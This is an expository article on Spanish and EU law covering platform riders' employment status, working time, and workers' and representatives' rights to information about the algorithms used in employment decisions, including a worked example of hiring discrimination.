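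Riders are not paid for time spent waiting for orders, which makes platform work worse in one way than a traditional zero-hour contract, under which someone is either working or free. A rider who connects for four hours and spends two and a half delivering earns nothing for the other hour and a half. Ginès argues that this waiting is working time under EU law because the rider must be able to take an order at once. The argument is harder to apply to someone who can refuse every order or who waits on two competing apps at the same time. Agreeing minimum hours in advance would partly solve that problem, since the company would know whose time it was paying for.

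The 2021 article in Labos links low pay to the number of people on the platform. A company that pays only for completed orders loses little by letting too many riders connect, and customers get faster service. The riders then compete for the same orders and stay connected for longer to earn the income they need. In a European survey that Ginès cites, about two thirds of platform workers worked at weekends, and a similar share worked at night. They also worked longer hours than people in traditional companies, but she notes that most also had another job, so platform work does not account for all of those hours.

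Platforms add game-like incentives such as points, levels and rankings. These can motivate people and speed up the work, but Ginès argues that they also lead riders to log on or accept orders against their own interests. She calls the effect on working time "algorithmic insecurity". Riders' hours next week depend on demand and on a score whose components they know only roughly and the company can change without telling them. Ginès expanded on these problems in a book published the same year, *El trabajo en plataformas digitales. Nuevas formas de precariedad*.

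### The Rider Law and its limits

The government, the two largest trade unions and the main employers' associations agreed on the Rider Law in the spring of 2021, and it took effect on 12 August. It presumes that people who deliver goods are employees if a company organises, directs or controls their work, even indirectly, through an algorithm on a digital platform. The Workers' Statute already contained a general presumption of employment, so riders mainly gained explicit recognition that control by algorithm counts as control by the company. A company could still dispute whether it exercised such control.

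Ginès i Fabrellas welcomed the presumption because riders had until then won their rights case by case in court, but she criticised how few people it covered. It excludes cleaning and care platforms, whose workers are mostly women, which she saw as a failure to consider gender. It also excludes people who do small tasks online, who according to her outnumber those it protects. Excluded workers can still claim to be employees under the ordinary definition, though care workers may also have to establish whether the platform or the household is their employer.

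She also objected that the law did not address hiring on demand. Riders would still have no guaranteed hours or pay, and would lose income when orders were scarce or the app broke down. Since she regards zero-hour contracts as already unlawful, her objection is best understood as a call for clear rules on platform working time, so that riders would not have to go to court again to enforce the existing general rules.

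Deliveroo left Spain in November 2021, while Glovo kept most of its riders self-employed and redesigned its app so that they could connect without booking slots. This removed much of the scoring system that the 2020 ruling had relied on, but Glovo still owned the brand and the app and dealt with the customers, so the market half of Ginès's test became more important. Labour inspectors continued to treat the riders as employees and imposed large fines. Since a December 2022 reform, persistently using false self-employment can also be a crime. Glovo announced in December 2024 that it would switch to employing its riders, while a Barcelona court was investigating its founder.

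### The EU directive of 2024

Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on platform work, adopted in October 2024, addresses much of Ginès's criticism about scope. It covers work that platforms organise with automated systems, whether people do it online or in person, so cleaning, care and small online tasks can fall within it. Member states must presume employment where the facts indicate direction and control, and the platform then has to prove otherwise. National law, collective agreements and practice, together with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, determine what counts as direction and control, so the result may still differ between countries.

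The directive also regulates the software, and many of these rules protect the genuinely self-employed as well:

- Platforms may not process data on a person's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while the person is not working.
- They must explain how their automated systems monitor people and make decisions, and assess the effects of those systems at least every two years.
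- A human being must take any decision to suspend or close an account.
- For employees, platforms must assess the risks to health and may not use automated systems that put undue pressure on them.

The last of these rules directly concerns scores and rankings. But the directive does not guarantee a minimum number of hours. Under an earlier one, Directive (EU) 2019/1152, countries that allow on-demand contracts must take measures against abuse, which may include limits on their use or a presumption of minimum hours. Ginès wants Spain to keep such contracts out.

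Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the platform directive into national law. Spain's Rider Law was not enough to comply, because its presumption of employment covers only delivery work. It is unclear whether Spain adopted the missing rules in time.

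## The right to know how an algorithm decides at work

The Rider Law also has a rule that applies to companies outside delivery. Any company that uses software to help decide who works when, who gets promoted or who loses a job must tell its workers' representatives what the software takes into account. Ginès i Fabrellas devoted most of her 2021 editorial on the reform to this rule. She called it pioneering in Europe, but thought legislators had missed the chance to confirm that each worker has a similar right to information.

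### What companies must tell workers' representatives

Article 64.4 of the Workers' Statute lists information that a works council may obtain from the company. Since the Rider Law took effect, the list has included the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms and artificial intelligence systems that affect decisions about working conditions or about getting and keeping a job. Staff delegates have the same right. Ginès reads the rule as covering decisions that software makes alone and those in which it only assists a manager. On that reading, a supermarket chain would have to explain a program that drafts rotas even if managers correct the drafts.

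How precisely a company can explain how its algorithm decides depends on the type of program. Spain's labour ministry, the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social, distinguishes in a guide to algorithms at work between programs that follow rules a programmer wrote and programs that derive their rules from statistical patterns in data. A company can copy out a written rule, such as one that gives Sunday shifts to whoever has worked the fewest. If a program has learned from thousands of past decisions, the company can list the data the program uses and perhaps say which items count most, but it may struggle to put the rule into words.

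Adrián Todolí Signes saw less novelty in the reform, writing in *Cambios normativos en la digitalización del trabajo* (2021) that both halves of the Rider Law only clarified duties that employers already had. Works councils could already give an opinion before a company introduced or changed a system for organising and monitoring work. The preamble to Law 12/2021, in the official gazette (BOE, 2021), partly supports him, since it describes the aim as specifying the representatives' right to information in digital workplaces. But representatives can't say much about a system whose variables they don't know, and Ginès considered the duty to disclose those variables the new part.

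The two scholars disagreed less than this suggests. Todolí also called the reform a first step towards regulating the effects of digital technology at work, and he thought that just clarifying riders' status could reduce lawsuits and contradictory judgments. Ginès made a similar argument for an individual right to information, which she believed already existed but needed to be stated clearly in Spanish law.

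Opponents of the decree-law that first introduced the rule challenged it before the Constitutional Court. According to the BOE (2023), they called it "extravagant" to include a general duty about algorithms in a law about one sector. They objected to the government using an urgent decree on delivery platforms to change the rights of all workers' representatives, so this isn't an argument against the duty itself. Parliament re-enacted the rule as ordinary legislation in September 2021, and it remains in force.

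A bigger weakness is that the right depends on having representatives. Workplaces with up to five employees elect none, and those with six to ten elect them only if most employees want to. Article 65 of the Workers' Statute also lets a company withhold trade secrets in exceptional cases, if disclosure could seriously harm it. The union confederation CCOO complains that companies are opaque about how they introduce artificial intelligence. A study it added to its *Guía para la intervención sindical* in 2026 partly covers how to get an impartial review when an employer refuses to give the information.

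### Why a list of variables may not reveal discrimination

Ginès named four risks of algorithmic management:

- Profiling requires a great deal of data, so the company has a reason to watch its workers more closely.
- Workers may not know what the company has inferred about them from that data. A program could, for example, treat a change in someone's habits as a sign that they are about to resign.
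- A biased variable or database produces discrimination that is automatic, systematic and chronic.
- A company may hide behind a system whose decisions it doesn't understand.

A list of parameters helps with some of these. Representatives who learn that a program uses location data can object to the tracking, and a manager who has to explain a program to them must first find out how it works. The list is much less useful against discrimination, so Ginès's first criticism of article 64.4 was that it requires no information on results. She wanted companies to provide statistics on how their systems affect hiring, promotion, pay and dismissal.

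In a hypothetical example, 100 men and 100 women apply to a company. Its program selects everyone who passes a skills test, can work at weekends and has had no break in employment for five years. Fifty men and fifty women meet the first two conditions. The third removes 10 of those men and 30 of those women, many of whom have taken time off to care for children. The program selects the remaining 40 men and 20 women.

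The works council receives three conditions that all look sensible and don't mention sex. It could suspect the third, but it couldn't tell whether that condition made any difference in practice. The results show that women's chances were half as good as men's. If both groups had the same chance, a gap this large would arise by luck only two or three times in a thousand.

The problem is harder to see in a program trained on a biased database. Two programs can use the same variables, yet one can give far more weight than the other to uninterrupted employment because the company's past managers did. A list of variables would not show this difference. The council would learn more from a list that included the weights, but it would still need to know how many men and women each variable affected.

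The figures of 40 and 20 do not prove that the company broke the law, because a neutral condition that particularly disadvantages one sex is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. Under article 96 of the 2011 act on the labour courts, if a worker presents well-founded indications of discrimination, which can include statistics, the employer must justify its conduct. The company would then have to explain why it needed five unbroken years, which would be difficult if the skills test already measured what the job required.

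Results also have limits. If 2 out of 5 men and 1 out of 5 women get through, the ratio is the same as before but could easily be due to chance, so statistics would reveal little about hiring in a small company. And without the variables, the council in the larger company would know about the gap but not which condition caused it. Because neither is enough alone, Ginès was right to ask for results as well as the parameters.

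Spanish law also partly fills the gap by requiring companies to give works councils data, at least once a year, on the proportion of women and men at different professional levels. Companies with 50 or more employees must also examine their hiring when they prepare an equality plan. The council could use this information to spot a shortage of women, but could not necessarily tell whether the program caused it, because the company may also receive few applications from women or have managers who reject them at interview.

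Ginès returned to the subject in a 2023 book on algorithms and artificial intelligence at work and in 2024 articles on biased algorithms and recruitment. In 2025 she published a chapter on staff selection and received a grant for work on algorithmic audits. An auditor can obtain the missing results by comparing a program's past decisions for men and women, or by resubmitting an application with one detail changed. If a rejected candidate gets an interview once a gap in their work history is filled, the auditor knows that the gap led to the rejection.

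### What the GDPR already gives each worker

Ginès's second criticism was that the final Rider Law gave individual workers no right to know the variables. The unions had asked for this right during the negotiations, but the employers' associations opposed it, arguing that an algorithm is a trade secret.

She did not think workers could derive such a right from article 64.4. The article mentions only their representatives, who may also have to keep what they learn confidential. She was surprised that the negotiators were arguing about the matter, because she believed the GDPR had already settled it. She accused them of negligently overlooking a regulation that applies directly in Spain.

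Her argument combines three articles of the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as rejecting a job application. Articles 13 and 14 require whoever makes such decisions to tell the person so and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the data come from that person, and article 14 when they come from elsewhere.

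The GDPR does not define "meaningful information". Ginès followed the Article 29 Working Party, a former advisory group of European data protection authorities, and interpreted the term as a clear and simple account of how the system works. The company should name the variables, say how much each one counts and explain what happens to people who meet or miss the required standard. A delivery company might tell a rider that accepted orders make up 60% of her score and availability at busy times 40%, and that riders with fewer than 70 points choose their hours last.

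The company would not have to hand over its code. Ginès thought the code might be a trade secret and that workers would gain little from "pages and pages" of it. This addresses much of the employers' objection, since a company can explain what it rewards without helping a competitor copy its software.

The answer is less complete for the variables and their weights. Ginès wrote that these could be a trade secret, which was one of her reasons for not reading article 64.4 as an individual right. But she also thought the GDPR entitled workers to the same kind of information, and a company can hardly keep information secret after telling every rider. Her two positions are compatible only if a worker's right to the information can sometimes override trade secrecy, and in 2021 it was unclear when it would.

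Employers may also fear that workers will change their behaviour to suit a score once they know how it works. The fear is reasonable if the score measures something only loosely related to good work, such as the number of emails sent. But if a company wants riders to accept orders and rewards them for doing so, it has little reason to object when they accept more orders.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on both the explanation and the secrecy on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked for the logic behind the check under article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to request this information. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide it without being asked. Because all three articles use the same phrase, the ruling is a good test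 of Ginès's reading, even though it concerned credit, not employment.

The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

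Ginès was therefore right that the GDPR requires an understandable explanation and not the code. She had also argued that the explanation must give the relative weight of each variable, but the Court did not expressly require this. An employer might comply by telling a candidate that one more year of experience would have secured an interview. The judgment also gives people a right she had not claimed, because the explanation must cover their own result as well as how the system works in general.

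The Court decided that a company cannot simply refuse access by citing trade secrets. It must submit the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. The employers' 2021 objection can still succeed in a particular case, but it did not justify leaving the right out of the Rider Law.

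A more serious obstacle for workers is that these GDPR rights cover only decisions a computer makes alone. A company could argue that a recruiter who approves the program's ranking has taken the decision. The Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It treated the calculation of a score as an automated decision in itself where another company relies heavily on it. Article 22 would probably also apply if a recruiter approved every ranking without looking at the applications, but it might not if the recruiter read them and often disagreed with the program. Article 64.4 avoids this difficulty because it also covers partly automated decisions.

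### The Spanish rule of 2026

Spanish labour law has since given employees an individual right to information about algorithms used at work. The BOE's *Real Decreto 723/2026, de 9 de septiembre* (2026) was published on 15 September 2026 and took effect on 5 October. It requires employers to tell each employee in writing about algorithmic or automated systems that play a part in certain decisions. Diario Sabemos' *Tu jefe ya no necesita conocerte para decidir sobre ti* (2026) lists these as decisions on working hours, tasks, pay, career progression, place of work and the end of the contract. Employers must also provide the systems' guidelines, criteria and operating rules.

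The labour ministry (Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social) had first proposed requiring less disclosure. Its draft of March 2026, *Real Decreto por el que se transpone la Directiva (UE) 2019/1152*, would have required employers to disclose only that such systems existed and which conditions they affected. An employee would have learned that a program assigned her shifts, but not why she repeatedly had to work Sundays. For variable pay, employers would also have had to explain the method of calculation, especially if an algorithm was involved.

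The ministry acted because Spain was late in implementing an EU directive on transparent working conditions. In its *Memoria del análisis de impacto normativo* (2026), the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social noted that the deadline had passed in August 2022 and that the European Commission had taken Spain to court in February 2026. The directive's list of what employers must disclose doesn't mention algorithms, so Spain added them. This addition matches much of what Ginès had asked for five years earlier, which the unions had also wanted.

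| What Ginès wanted in 2021 | The 2026 decree |
| --- | --- |
| A right for each worker | Yes, for employees |
| The variables | Yes, as criteria and operating rules |
| The relative weight of each variable | Not expressly |
| The consequences of meeting or missing a standard | Not expressly, though operating rules may include them |
| Clear rules on timing and form | Yes, in writing from the start of the job |
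| Statistics on results | No |

The detail on timing improves on the GDPR, which Ginès had criticised as too general. Employers used to have two months after hiring to provide basic information about a job. The Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social announced in *El Gobierno aprueba blindar el derecho a la información* (2026) that new employees would have it from the start. Existing employees whose contracts lack the information can ask for it, and the company must reply within 30 days. Rijo (2026) counts these as working days in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*. The EU directive also requires written notice of changes by the day they take effect, which matters for riders whose scores used to change without warning.

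The Workers' Statute requires this kind of written information only for employment lasting more than four weeks, so people in shorter jobs may get none. The ministry kept that threshold in its March draft.

Businesses complained of "more bureaucracy", as Palacios (2026) reported in *Preocupación en las empresas y autónomos por las nuevas obligaciones*. They were objecting to the whole decree, which also covers matters such as training and trial periods. Companies with workers' representatives should have had an explanation of their algorithms ready since 2021, so most of the extra work on algorithms falls on companies without representatives. CCOO welcomed the decree but, according to Otero (2026) in *La IA entra en el contrato laboral*, thought that measures requiring new legislation were still pending.

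The decree does little for job seekers. An employer gives the information to the person it hires, so the 80 women whom the invented company turned down would receive nothing. They would have to rely on the GDPR. In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency warned employers that they must respect the GDPR right not to be subject to fully automated decisions when they use artificial intelligence to filter CVs, according to *La AEPD avisa* (Murcia, 2026). The agency also expects an impact assessment, real human supervision and verifiable audits before a company screens candidates this way, according to *Qué exige la AEPD antes de usar IA para cribar candidaturas* (Sáenz, 2026). Such audits could produce the figures that Ginès wanted, though workers' representatives would still need a right to see them.

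Villa Fombuena (2025) argues that transparency is not enough, because an explanation does not protect workers who have no power to influence a system's design, check how it behaves or challenge it when it discriminates. She wants collective bargaining to give them that power. Her criticism applies to much of the 2026 decree. An employee who learns that refusing Sunday shifts lowers her score still has to accept the shifts or the lower score, unless she can show that the rule is unlawful. A works council that knows the rule can try to negotiate a different one, but article 64.4 requires the company only to inform the council, not to reach an agreement with it.
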